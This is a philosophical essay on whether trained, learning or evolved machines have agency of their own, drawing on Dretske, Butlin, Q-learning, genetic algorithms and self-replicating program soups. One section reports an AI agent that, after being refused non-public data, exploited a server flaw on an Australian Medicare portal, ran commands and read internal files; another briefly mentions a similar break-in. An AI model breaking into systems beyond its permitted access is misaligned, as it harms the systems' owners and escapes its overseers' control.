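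Köhler agrees about who is responsible but denies that the car and passenger act together. On the account of joint action that he thinks suits Nyholm best, each party must intend that *they* do the thing. But the car need only intend to reach the address, and the passenger to use the car to get home. He suggests that the passenger uses the car as an instrument, as people use horses to travel and dogs to find drugs. These animals are minimal agents, and people are still responsible for how they use them. Breeders must train a police dog well enough for its job and warn buyers of the risks, while handlers must keep it from harming bystanders. Köhler thinks AI designers are subject to stricter norms than breeders because designers have much more control over what they make.

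If the comparison with animals holds, a machine can be an agent while people remain responsible for what it does. But this may not completely close the gap in responsibility. If a dog bit someone even though its breeder and handler had taken every reasonable precaution, perhaps nobody would be to blame, although someone might still have to pay compensation.

Difficulty in blaming any one person for an accident doesn't show that the machine acted. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing and exaggerated claims about reliability among the causes, and reports that the researchers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any one person. The difficulty came from the number of people involved, so it gives no reason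 to think that the Therac-25 was an agent.

### The Medicare intrusion

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was doing an internal test, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that the agent's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI meant the agent to use public statistics.

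Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises the events from documents released in parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare statistics portal, where it found a flaw that let it run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

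The Australian government held OpenAI answerable for its agent's break-in, although nobody was steering the agent or had told it to break in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", as Live Science reports, but he took his complaint to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent future attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

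Much of the criticism concerned what OpenAI did afterwards. Its security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, but the company did not notify Services Australia until 10 September, and then it used an email address meant for tip-offs from the public. People at OpenAI made those decisions, so blaming them for the late email has no bearing on whether the agent acted when it entered the server.

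On 10 November Albanese announced that the government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. The government did not release the review's findings, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes. One recommendation is to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a set time, and another is to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* explains that the offence would apply if a model engages in harmful activity and the company that developed it took no reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Albanese also promised a regulator with the power to penalise AI companies, and The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that he plans to introduce the legislation in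 2027.

OpenAI's position under existing law is less clear. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news aggregator's article, says that the agent's access broke no current law. Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), which draws on the Associated Press, says that it is still unclear whether the access broke the law, and that accepting the recommendations did not create any new offence. OpenAI has had to explain itself and apologise, but no one has punished it. According to Head Topics, the Federal Police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and observers don't expect OpenAI to face consequences.

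The case can't show whether the designer, the trainer or the operator is answerable, because OpenAI was all three. It also can't show that the agent did nothing. The proposed offence would attribute the harmful conduct to the model and the fault to the company that failed to prevent it, which resembles the division between the bus driver and his employer. Legislators could adopt that wording without believing that models are agents. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke compared the model to a gun, saying that nobody should be able to argue that they didn't know "the computer was loaded". Albanese had spoken of it more like a person who won't take no for an answer. Both men wanted companies to answer for such incidents, so their view of who was answerable didn't depend on which comparison was right.

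Lawyers draw a similar distinction when they consider who would pay. The law firm Stewarts' article *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), about OpenAI agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July, treats software as the "immediate perpetrator" of such an attack. But it says the operator's errors and omissions insurance will generally apply only if someone alleges a wrongful act by the operator.

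The agent's behaviour is better evidence about its agency than the search for someone to blame. When it was denied access to one source, it tried another, and when the ordinary route failed there, it found an improper one, apparently to get the same figure. A semaphore can't adapt in this way. Kenton and colleagues test for this kind of flexibility, but a single episode doesn't establish that the agent would have left the server alone if breaking in had been no use to it.

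A defender of inherited agency can say that the break-in was only a means to OpenAI's end, much like the subsidiary intentions that Samuel attributed to programmers. But if an office worker picked the lock of a records office to get a figure for her employer, the lock-picking would still be her act. The defender might answer that she selects her means in a way that the agent does not. That may be true, but the objection concerns the agent's abilities and would apply even if nobody had assigned the task. The defender could make a better case for a human source by pointing to the model's training rather than to OpenAI's request for a statistic. OpenAI also trained the model, and that training may explain why the agent kept looking for a way in after it was refused.

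## Does learning from reward give a machine goals of its own?

Training affects how a machine responds to every later instruction, so its aims are more likely to come from its trainers than from its operators. But some have thought that training could also give a machine something that nobody put into it. Alan Turing suggested this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in reply to Ada Lovelace. She had written in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing answered that the machines Lovelace knew gave her no reason to expect more, but that this did not rule out later machines doing more. He also asked whether anyone could be certain that their own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching.

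Turing proposed building a machine that resembled a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educating it. Its makers would design it to become less likely to repeat whatever it did shortly before a punishment signal, and more likely to repeat whatever led up to a reward signal. Turing taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

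Turing expected reward and punishment to be only part of the machine's education. If a teacher communicates in no other way, the number of rewards and punishments limits how much information the teacher can pass on. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. A trainer who gives a thousand yes-or-no signals supplies at most a thousand bits, about as much as 125 characters of plain text. If the machine learns anything more detailed than that, the detail must come from its initial structure or from what it encounters during training. An aim, however, can take very little information to specify, as in Samuel's program, where a single plus or minus sign decided whether the machine played checkers or give-away.

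### How learning can put thought in charge

Dretske's theory of action explains how learning could affect whose purposes guide a system's behavior. It starts from indicators, states that occur only when something else is the case, as smoke occurs only where there is fire. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, notes that most indicators go unused, but some become parts of systems in which their function is to indicate. The metal strip in a thermostat indicates the temperature, and doing so is its function because the designer chose it for that job.

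The bird that learns to eat red pellets also has an indicator, a visual state, but nobody gave that state its function. It acquired the function of indicating pellets when learning connected it to pecking. If the state had indicated gravel instead, pecking would have brought no reward and no connection would have formed. Once the state has its function, it can also misrepresent what is there, for example if a red bead produces it and the bird pecks at the bead.

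Dretske can therefore say that a thought governs the pecking, since the state causes the pecking because of what the state is about. According to Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, Dretske identifies a basic desire for something with the tendency to form connections of this kind when behaviour produces that thing. On this account, the bird's desire for palatable food is its readiness to learn whatever brings it.

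The bird and the thermostat differ in why a trigger produces the effect it does. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, calls the event that sets off an effect its triggering cause, and whatever made the trigger produce that effect a structuring cause. In Ludwig's house, a fall in temperature below 68 degrees Fahrenheit triggers the heater. It turns on the heater rather than the washing machine because of how somebody installed the thermostat, which is the structuring cause. A pellet triggers the bird's pecking, but the structuring cause is the bird's own experience with pellets, so the explanation doesn't need to mention anyone else's purpose.

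Dretske had a general reason for not using other people's purposes to explain a thing's thoughts. *Robot Intentionality III*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, quotes a passage in which he says that understanding thought requires a recipe for making it, and that a recipe for candy can't list candy among the ingredients. Explaining a thing's thoughts by how other people interpret it would be like making "one person's candy out of another person's candy". The thermostat's strip has this problem because its function comes from people's purposes. The bird's visual state avoids the problem if it acquired its function through learning.

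### Must the connection be learned?

Dretske's *Can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) argues that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible. As Butlin reports the argument, genuine intelligence must be a product of learning, and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske had discussed learning in artificial networks in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*.

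The argument seems to depend on what "artificial" means. If it means only that people made the thing, artificial things can be products of learning in the relevant sense. People made AlexNet, but it learned which patterns to treat as signs of a panda. Breeders produced the greyhound, but a greyhound can still learn its way home. If "artificial" means that people installed the connections that govern its behaviour, Dretske's conclusion follows from his theory, but it doesn't apply to machines that form those connections by learning.

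*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply in the same journal, doubts that even installed states must be excluded. It distinguishes a system acquiring a state that represents something from a state coming to represent something. An engineer could install a state that represents nothing yet but is "destined" to represent a particular thing and to affect behaviour accordingly. For instance, a tomato-picking robot might leave the factory with a circuit that responds to ripe fruit, and keep using it only because the circuit proves reliable in the field. The engineer would have predicted what the circuit came to represent, but that alone would not make the representation the engineer's.

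According to Butlin, Dennett (1991) challenged the learning requirement in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, arguing that it is unclear why learning must set up the relationship between a condition, an inner state and a behaviour when evolution or design could do the same. Dennett (1974) had already compared natural selection with the Law of Effect, the principle that animals repeat behaviour that has rewarding results. He valued both because they explain apparent purpose without assuming a purpose at the start, so if this is what makes learning special, it makes evolution equally special.

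The obvious argument for requiring agents to learn is that thermostats and plants would otherwise be agents. Dretske's example is the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Some state inside the plant must correlate with the season and cause the change, but it is hard to believe that a thought about summer governs the flowers. Butlin finds this argument unsatisfying by itself. He suggests adding that an agent must be autonomous in the sense used in a standard AI textbook, which means having some independence from what its designers knew. He then grants Dretske the learning requirement to pursue another problem.

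Neither side of this dispute gives much support to the view that machines have only their designers' agency. If Dennett is right, design can set up the same relationship as learning, so being designed can't disqualify a machine from having its own agency. If Dretske's general theory is right, design does disqualify the responses that a designer installs, but a response that the machine learned is more like the bird's pecking than the thermostat's switching.

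### Acting now for the sake of later

Butlin objects that Dretske's theory counts too many machines as agents. AlexNet, for example, meets the theory's conditions. During training, certain patterns of activity in the network come to correlate with pictures of pandas, and learning connects those patterns to the label "panda" because of that correlation. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything. It has a function, as a heart does, but it wasn't trained to bring about any further result by classifying pictures.

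Butlin therefore proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions. First, it must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning. Second, that process must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it is influenced by information about which inputs follow which outputs, and that it functions to promote a specific kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction. A system trained by reinforcement learning can meet both conditions, because it can learn to choose an action for what that action makes possible later.

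Q-learning, the method behind the Atari-playing system DQN, shows how this works. If Q(s, a) is the system's current estimate for taking action a in state s, the correction it makes after each action depends on the temporal-difference error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the system has just received, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the action that currently has the highest estimated value in that state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The system then changes Q(s, a) by the error multiplied by a fraction called the learning rate.

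Suppose a game begins with a choice between a coin and a key. The coin ends the game, and the system already values taking it at 2. Taking the key earns nothing, but it lets the player open a chest worth 10 points, after which the game ends. The learning rate is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the estimates for the key and the chest both start at zero. If the system takes the key and opens the chest three times, its estimates change as follows:

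| Pass | Value of taking the key | Value of opening the chest |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

On the first pass, the error for the key is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0, so its value stays at zero. The error for the chest is 10, and half of that is 5. On the second pass, the key leads to a state whose best action is now worth 5, so the error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the key's value rises to 2.25, which is already higher than the coin's. On the third pass, the chest is worth 7.5, so the error for the key is 0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25 = 4.5, which adds another 2.25. With enough further passes, the key's value would approach 9. The system has to try actions whose estimated values are still low, or it would take the coin every time and never find the chest.

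This system comes to prefer taking the key only because of what follows. Nobody labelled that action correct, and it never earned a point itself. AlexNet could not learn such a preference, since its answers have no effect on its next input.

The system's designers still decided a good deal in this example. They chose what would count as reward, set the reward for the chest, and, by setting γ, chose how far the system would sacrifice present reward for future reward. If γ had been 0.1, the key's value could never have risen above 1, and the system would have gone on preferring the coin.

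Butlin tests the account on other systems. In a bandit problem, a system must learn which of several options gives the most reward, but its choices don't change the situation it faces. Systems built only for this problem learn from rewards, yet Butlin thinks they generally aren't agents. He also excludes planners that search a model their programmer supplied, because they don't learn. He does count R-Max as an agent. It records where each action leads and what reward to expect there, then calculates several steps ahead and takes the first action in the most rewarding sequence. He has since argued that systems that search a model this way can reasonably be said to act for reasons, which is more than minimal agency requires.

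Forward search also helps with one objection to Dretske. Ludwig points out that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. Someone who believes that you have insulted him might strike you, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. A state that learning has connected to one movement, such as pecking, is therefore a poor model of belief. R-Max's record of where actions lead is more flexible, because the information that a key opens a chest could lead the system to take the key if the chest holds points, or to leave it if opening the chest loses points. This makes the gap between learned responses and beliefs look smaller, though it doesn't answer all of Ludwig's objections.

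Butlin explains what it is to have a goal by extending the idea of a selected function. A trait's selected function is the past effect that explains why selection or learning kept the trait. Learning can give functions to parts of AlexNet, such as the connections that help it recognise pandas. Goals, on Butlin's account, belong to whole systems. A system has a goal when it stores information about how its outputs relate to later feedback, and uses that information to change itself in ways that make greater reward more likely. We can then explain what the system does over an episode by what its actions contribute to reward.

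### Copies and histories

On this account, whether something is an agent depends on its past. If engineers stop DQN from learning and let it play on with a fixed policy, Butlin says it is still an agent, because its moves still result from the right kind of learning. If they then used supervised learning to train a second network to copy DQN's policy exactly, the two networks would make the same moves. Butlin denies that the copy would be an agent, because it would have learned its moves by matching examples rather than from what the moves led to, as DQN did.

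The copy is a good candidate for inherited agency. It takes the key because another system learned that doing so earns reward. DQN, by contrast, learned from the results of its own play. The argument that trained machines inherit their aims has to apply to both, and it is much less convincing for DQN.

Some philosophers will object to letting history make so much difference. Ludwig imagines becoming convinced that someone, perhaps oneself, has existed for only five minutes. We would still explain that person's actions by his reasons, although he has almost no learning history. Butlin, by contrast, accepts that "swampman", an exact replica of an adult human who emerges by chance from a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. That is hard to believe of something that can walk and talk like anyone else. If Ludwig is right, DQN's present abilities matter more than how it got them, and the copy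 may be an agent too. It would not follow that the network's goals belong to its trainer.

### Language models

In 2022 Butlin argued that language models that have only been pre-trained are not agents. When such a model writes a paragraph, each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so its outputs affect its later inputs. During pre-training they did not, because the model was learning to predict text that people had already written. It therefore could not have learned to choose a word for what that word would make possible. These models resemble the network that copies DQN. The people who wrote the text often had reasons for putting one sentence before another, but the model learned to reproduce the order without being rewarded for what the order achieved.

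Reinforcement learning complicates this conclusion. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning GPT-3 with rewards for responses that people judged good. If each response counts as one output, the training is close to a bandit problem, since the response earns a reward but doesn't affect the next prompt. If each word counts as an output, every word changes the model's next input and the reward depends on the whole sequence. Whether the training gives the model goals could therefore depend on whether we count responses or words as outputs.

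Training on longer tasks removes much of this difficulty. When a model learns to repair software by running code, reading the error message and trying again, its actions change what it sees next, and the reward may depend on whether the program finally works. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes reinforcement learning on tasks that included software engineering and search. Butlin wrote that a language-producing system could choose outputs for the sake of later ones only if its outputs affected its later inputs during training and it had some way to evaluate sequences of outputs. Such training appears to meet both conditions, so some language models would probably now count as agents on his account.

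Others connect agency in current systems with reward or foresight. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, calls reinforcement learning algorithms the basis for agency in artificial systems. He illustrates this partly with a step-by-step answer to a riddle about how many sisters a girl's brother has. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency as the ability to model the results of one's possible actions, and allows that artificial systems could have it. A language model might acquire some of this ability from text alone. Butlin noted in 2022 that a chatbot good at predicting people's replies would have part of what it needs to choose its words for their effects, though it would also need to evaluate the conversations that might follow.

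Even if a language model is an agent on these accounts, some of what it does may not express a goal of its own. Butlin says that reinforcement learning systems become agents gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what they do. A language model first learns a wide range of behaviour by imitation, and reward then strengthens some of it. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal might have kept trying because earlier training had rewarded it for finishing tasks. Or it might have imitated the persistence of people who have written about getting round computer problems. Its persistence would count as pursuing a goal in Butlin's sense only if the first explanation were right.

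### Whose goal does the rat have?

Someone who thinks a trained machine's agency comes from whoever rewards it can accept almost all of this. The system may learn for itself that the key leads to the chest, but the chest is worth reaching only because the trainer rewards it. As Berkich describes the sceptic's position, a robot's design "tethers it to the roboticist's intentions", and a reward rule could tether a trained system to its trainer's intentions in the same way.

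People also train animals with rewards. Stich describes a rat in a Skinner box, a cage with a bar that can release food. When the experimenter closes a switch, a light goes on and the bar starts to work. After training, a hungry rat presses the bar as soon as it sees the light. The experimenter chose the light, the bar, the food and the rule that connects them. But it would be odd to say that she is pressing the bar by means of the rat, or that the rat, which wants food, is pursuing her goal of learning about conditioning.

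When an experimenter trains a rat to press a bar for food, the choice of reward explains how the rat came to press the bar, but the rat's own learning and hunger explain why it presses now. The same can be true of machines and their trainers. The engineers who trained the game-playing program DQN wanted to show that one method could learn many games. DQN's actions tended to raise its score in whichever game it was playing. The engineers used the score to reach their own goal, as the experimenter used food, but that goal was different from the one the training made DQN pursue.

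Stich has another example that separates the two even more clearly. Fido's owner, Clyde, is usually kind, but when he comes home drunk he fumbles with the lock and then beats the dog. After some beatings, Fido hides in the basement whenever he hears fumbling at the door. Clyde's beatings produced this behaviour, so in a sense he trained the dog, but he never meant to teach Fido to hide and may be annoyed that he can't find him. Fido's hiding can't get its purpose from Clyde, who has no such purpose.

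Now suppose Clyde had wanted a dog that hid, and had fumbled and beaten Fido to get one. Fido would have heard the same sounds, felt the same blows and learned the same response. Clyde's plan would have changed nothing that happened to the dog, so it's difficult to see how it could turn Fido's attempt to avoid a beating into Clyde's act. Clyde would be more to blame because his cruelty was deliberate, but Fido would be no less an agent. If the same is true of machines, the fact that a trainer intended a behaviour doesn't show that it belongs only to the trainer.

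Stich used these animals to make a different point, which is a problem for anyone who attributes goals to learning systems. The rat's inner state indicates that the light is on, but also that the second switch is closed and that pressing the bar will produce Rat Chow, or food. Stich doubts that Dretske's notion of function can settle which of these the state represents. Similarly, one could ask whether DQN pursues points, the pixels that display them or the reward signal they produce. Machines sometimes learn aims that differ from the intended ones, and if this question has no definite answer, it will be hard to say exactly how far DQN's goal matches its trainer's.

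### What the rat brings to its training

The comparison also favours the sceptic in one respect, because the experimenter didn't create the rat's hunger. She could use it, or increase it by withholding food, but the rat was hungry before it met her. Once it has eaten enough, it will lose interest in the bar. DQN did not seek points until its engineers made them the reward. If they had put a minus sign in front of the score, the same training would have taught it to avoid them.

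Dretske's account of desire strengthens this objection. If a basic desire for food is a tendency to learn whatever brings food, then whoever writes a machine's reward rule and learning algorithm writes its basic desires. Learning produces the machine's beliefs about what leads to reward, and perhaps its desire for keys, but the tendency to be reinforced by points has to exist before learning can start. Samuel could therefore say that the key is only a subsidiary aim, even though the machine discovered it.

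But the rat didn't give itself hunger either, and its hunger is still its own. The sceptic has to explain why a machine with a stipulated reward has no goal of its own when the rat does. One possible difference is that food keeps the rat alive, whereas DQN is no better off with a high score. On that view, a machine could have goals only if it had something at stake, perhaps because it had to maintain itself.

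Another candidate is feeling. Hunger is unpleasant, and eating relieves it, but a low score may not feel like anything to DQN. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin asks what an AI system would need besides consciousness to have experiences that feel good or bad. He therefore doesn't assume that a machine feels rewarded just because it learns from reward. Someone could accept that DQN has goals in his minimal sense and still think that achieving them matters only to the people who use it.

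James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954 that rats would press a lever to receive a mild electric current in certain parts of the brain. The current didn't feed the rats or keep them alive, and the experimenters decided when it would flow. The rats still learned to press the lever, and they were the ones pressing it, so a reward can be artificial and useless to an animal without making the behaviour the experimenter's. The sceptic can reply that the current worked only because the rats' brains had evolved to make them seek food, water and mates. DQN has no such history, and its disposition to learn from reward exists only because engineers wrote it. The dispute is therefore about whether a disposition to pursue things must have grown out of needs to belong to the thing that has it.

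## Does evolving a program remove the designer?

The engineers who built DQN wrote its learning rule. A genetic algorithm lets people leave much more of a program to chance and selection, so evolved programs are a harder case for the view that a machine's agency comes from its makers. A very small example shows what the makers still contribute.

### One generation of a genetic algorithm

Suppose someone evolves strings of five bits and scores each string by the number of ones in it. A computer generates four strings at random and keeps the two with the highest scores. It makes two new strings by cutting both after the second bit and swapping their ends. It makes two more by copying each of the strings it kept and flipping one random bit in each copy.

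| Generation | String | Ones | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01100 | 2 | random |
| 1 | 11010 | 3 | random |
| 1 | 00001 | 1 | random |
| 1 | 10110 | 3 | random |
| 2 | 11110 | 4 | start of 11010, end of 10110 |
| 2 | 10010 | 2 | start of 10110, end of 11010 |
| 2 | 11011 | 4 | 11010 with its last bit flipped |
| 2 | 00110 | 2 | 10110 with its first bit flipped |

The average score rises from 2.25 to 3. If the computer then cuts the two best new strings after the third bit and swaps their ends, one of the results is 11111, which has the highest possible score.

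The person who set this up chose the encoding, which allows only strings of five bits, and the methods of variation. She also chose the fitness function and the environment in which the computer applies it. Here the environment is trivial, but for a program that controls a walking robot it would include the floor, gravity and the robot's legs. She did not choose the first four strings or which bits to flip, and she did not write 11111.

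The designer could easily have written this program herself, since anyone who understands this test can see the answer. Walking is different, because someone can measure how far a robot walks without knowing how to make it balance. She can set that test without knowing which program is best, just as someone can write "the smallest prime number above a trillion" without working out which number it is. This is true even if, as a defender of inherited agency could say, the test and the environment together already determine the best program. Genetic algorithms also often stop at a good program rather than the best one, and which one they reach depends on chance events during the run.

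A sceptic can use the argument in *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* to say that an evolved program's agency comes from whoever directs the evolution. This view has some merit, because most useful features of the winning program survived because the director's test selected for them. Similarly, a publisher who rejects drafts until one suits her has considerable control over a book without writing any of it.

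The director sets the test but doesn't write the program that passes it. Similarly, when a city holds a competition to design a library, the jury writes the brief and picks the winner, and nobody calls the jury the architect. The comparison partly helps the sceptic, because a competition has architects, while a genetic algorithm has only random changes. Even if the director didn't write the winning program, the program needn't be the author of anything, and the solution may have no author.

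It is also unclear what aim the director has passed on. The string 11111 isn't trying to contain ones. Even a program that makes a robot walk well may only move its legs in a fixed rhythm, without tracking how far the robot has gone. Selection for distance gives that program a function, as selection gave the heart one, but on Butlin's account it has no goal, because it has never learned anything. Evolution can produce programs that go on to learn, and those might have goals, though not necessarily the director's.

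### The sheepdog

Selective breeding works in much the same way. Shepherds bred the dogs that gathered sheep well and kept the others from breeding. They set the test, and the hills and sheep were the environment, but nobody designed the dogs' nervous systems. Herding is a kind of hunting that stops short of the kill, so breeders took a behaviour that once got the animal food and put it to human use.

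When a collie runs behind a straying ewe, few people would say that the agency is the breeder's, who may have died a century ago. The shepherd who whistles commands has a better claim, but even he doesn't decide where the dog puts its feet. Breeders directed the collie's evolution, but its agency isn't merely derived from theirs. Directing a thing's evolution is therefore not enough to make its agency merely derived.

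The sceptic can retreat to a narrower objection. Sheepdog breeders started with an animal that already perceived, wanted and acted, so they only had to redirect its agency, whereas a genetic algorithm starts with random strings. The sheepdog shows that an agent's descendants can still be agents after people have selected them for a purpose, but not that such selection can produce an agent where there was none.

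That reply is fair, but it changes the argument. The objection to an evolved program is now that the process began without agents, which can't be a problem in itself, since the dog's remote ancestors weren't agents either. The sceptic would have to add that a process can lead from non-agents to agents only if nobody directs it, and it's hard to see why that would be so. The director decides which candidates get copied, and if an accident had removed exactly the same candidates, the same program would have resulted.

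### Evolution without a test

Some programs do evolve without anyone scoring them. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray built a virtual computer called Tierra. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), Ray wrote a program that copied itself, then let a colony of programs, including that one, mutate and compete for processor time and memory. Some of the programs that evolved were parasites on others, and some lived in symbiosis. The parasites spread only because they were good at getting copied.

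Ray still had to write the first replicator. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that began without one. Its "primordial soup" initially contained 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. In the programming language, BFF, only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. These move two pointers along the string, add or subtract one, copy a byte between the pointers' positions, or mark the ends of a loop. A program and its data share the same string, so a program can overwrite itself as it runs.

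In each round, the computer joined random pairs of programs end to end and ran each pair as a single 128-byte program for a limited number of steps. It then separated the halves and returned them to the soup. It also made occasional random mutations. The computer did not score the programs, and the number of programs stayed fixed while their contents changed.

The team detected self-replicators by checking how well the soup compressed, since a soup full of copies compresses better than random bytes. In 40% of 1,000 runs, replicators took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. One replicator contains a short loop that copies the program byte by byte onto its neighbour. The loop writes the copy in reverse, but the copy is identical because the program reads the same in both directions.

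Replicators rarely took over early. After 128 rounds, they had taken over only three of 1,000 soups. Takeovers were also about as common without random mutation as with it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

A later paper from the same group at Google casts doubt on that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, looked for the first replicator instead of waiting for a takeover. They ran each candidate beside random noise, ran whatever it had written beside fresh noise, and so on for five steps, then checked how many bytes had survived. The soup went through about 5 million programs on average before a replicator appeared. Drawing strings entirely at random took 29 million. But when they drew instructions half the time, the average fell to 450,000, and when they added one more byte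 that helps a program line up its pointers with its neighbour, it fell to 94,000. That is about 53 times fewer than in the soup. (The paper says 25 times, which fits its count of interactions, each involving two programs, better than its count of programs.)

When Knierim and colleagues limited how far programs could build on fragments that others had copied and combined, replicators still appeared but did not take over. So chance can produce a replicator, at least if the bytes are well chosen, but the replicator can spread only by overwriting other programs.

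These results show that the designer still has a lot of influence. Whoever sets the mixture of bytes can make replicators many times more common without writing one. The choice of language matters too. In a variant of Forth, replicators took over nearly every soup within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, none emerged even after billions of executions, although handwritten ones could take over.

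But people can influence what is likely to evolve without setting an aim for it. If the sceptic wants to trace the replicator's copying to a director, the only candidates are the people who built the soup, and they wanted to learn how life might begin, which is not an aim the replicator shares.

It probably isn't trying to do anything else either. It runs the same loop whatever is next to it, and would keep doing so even if copying led to its destruction, so it fails Kenton and colleagues' test, as the thermostat does. But its copying loop does have a selected function, because the loop is still there as a result of earlier copies copying it. A program's parts can therefore have functions that nobody chose, though this is far from enough to make the program an agent.

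### Evolving a moral agent

In *Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, Gudmunsen (2023) argues that a moral agent must be autonomous and respond adequately to moral reasons, and that ordinary artificial systems can't meet both conditions. He thinks the best hope of creating an artificial moral agent is to let one evolve.

His main example is Avida, a platform on which digital organisms execute a "genome" of instructions, reproduce with mutations and compete. In 2011 Clune and colleagues added a possible mutation that disposed an organism to help genetically similar organisms at some disadvantage to itself. The organisms that helped their kin did better than those that helped everyone and better than the original ones, much as the biological theory of kin selection predicts.

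Gudmunsen counts such organisms as agents, because on his account an agent only has to interact with its environment systematically and have some capacity for representation and motivation. But he thinks they lack autonomy. The experimenters wrote the helping mutation, included it in the list of possible mutations and built a world that would show whether it was advantageous. He says that the designers' "causal fingerprints" are still on the organisms.

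To remove the designer's influence, Gudmunsen proposes evolution with no fixed end. The world would need enough variety, such as changing temperatures, land and sea, and prey and predators, that no one way of living could win permanently. It would also need a simulated physics detailed enough for bodies to evolve from something like cells, so the organisms would not be limited to a programmer's list of abilities. Designers would still have to create the first organisms and the world, but they could automate this, generate thousands of versions and pick one at random. Gudmunsen compares the designers to gods and argues that they should refuse to intervene.

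The random choice is the weakest part of the proposal. Suppose that one of 10,000 worlds is the most likely to produce brains. The same organisms evolve there, with the same abilities and struggles, whether a designer selects that world for this reason or a die roll selects it. If the designer's choice makes them less autonomous, their autonomy depends on an event that makes no difference to what they can do.

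Gudmunsen also expects cooperation, and eventually something like the morality of chimpanzees, to evolve in almost any sufficiently complex world. He argues that game theory supports this. Yet he says that organisms do not evolve to cooperate in a world where one can gain only if another loses. Whether they cooperate therefore depends partly on the rules of the world, and a designer who sets those rules may decide more about the organisms' morals than he intends.

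Mental representation, which chimpanzee-like morality seems to require, presents a similar trade-off. Designers could wait for it to evolve, which might never happen, or build it in and so shape the result themselves. Gudmunsen describes the whole plan as speculative, but he does suggest how people might use an artificial chimpanzee. They would isolate the part that responds to moral reasons and connect it to a translator that describes real situations in the terms of the simulated world. People would then again be deciding what the evolved capacity was for, even if they had left the organisms alone while it evolved.

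### Organisms that make themselves

Another tradition holds that neither learning nor selection is enough, because an agent has to produce and maintain itself. This view draws on a contrast between organisms and machines that Immanuel Kant described in his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). One wheel in a watch moves another but does not produce it, and a watch cannot replace a missing part, repair itself or make another watch. A tree makes the material it grows from and produces leaves that in turn keep it alive. Each part of an organism exists both because of the other parts and for their sake, whereas the cause of a watch lies outside it.

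In the 1960s the philosopher Hans Jonas connected this with metabolism. An organism constantly exchanges matter with its surroundings, so it doesn't depend on any particular bit of matter, but it dies if the exchange stops. Jonas called this "needful freedom". He also argued that people decide what counts as one artifact, whereas an organism's identity is "owned by, not loaned to" it.

In their 2009 paper *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde developed these ideas into the theory under which bacteria count as minimal agents. They set three conditions for agency.

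The first is individuality, which means that the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A table, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues say that people call a robot one system mostly for the same kind of reason, even though its frame holds its parts together. They argue that not every agent can need an observer to mark its boundary, because the observer is also an agent and would need another observer, and so on for ever. A cell doesn't need an observer to mark its boundary because it makes its own membrane.

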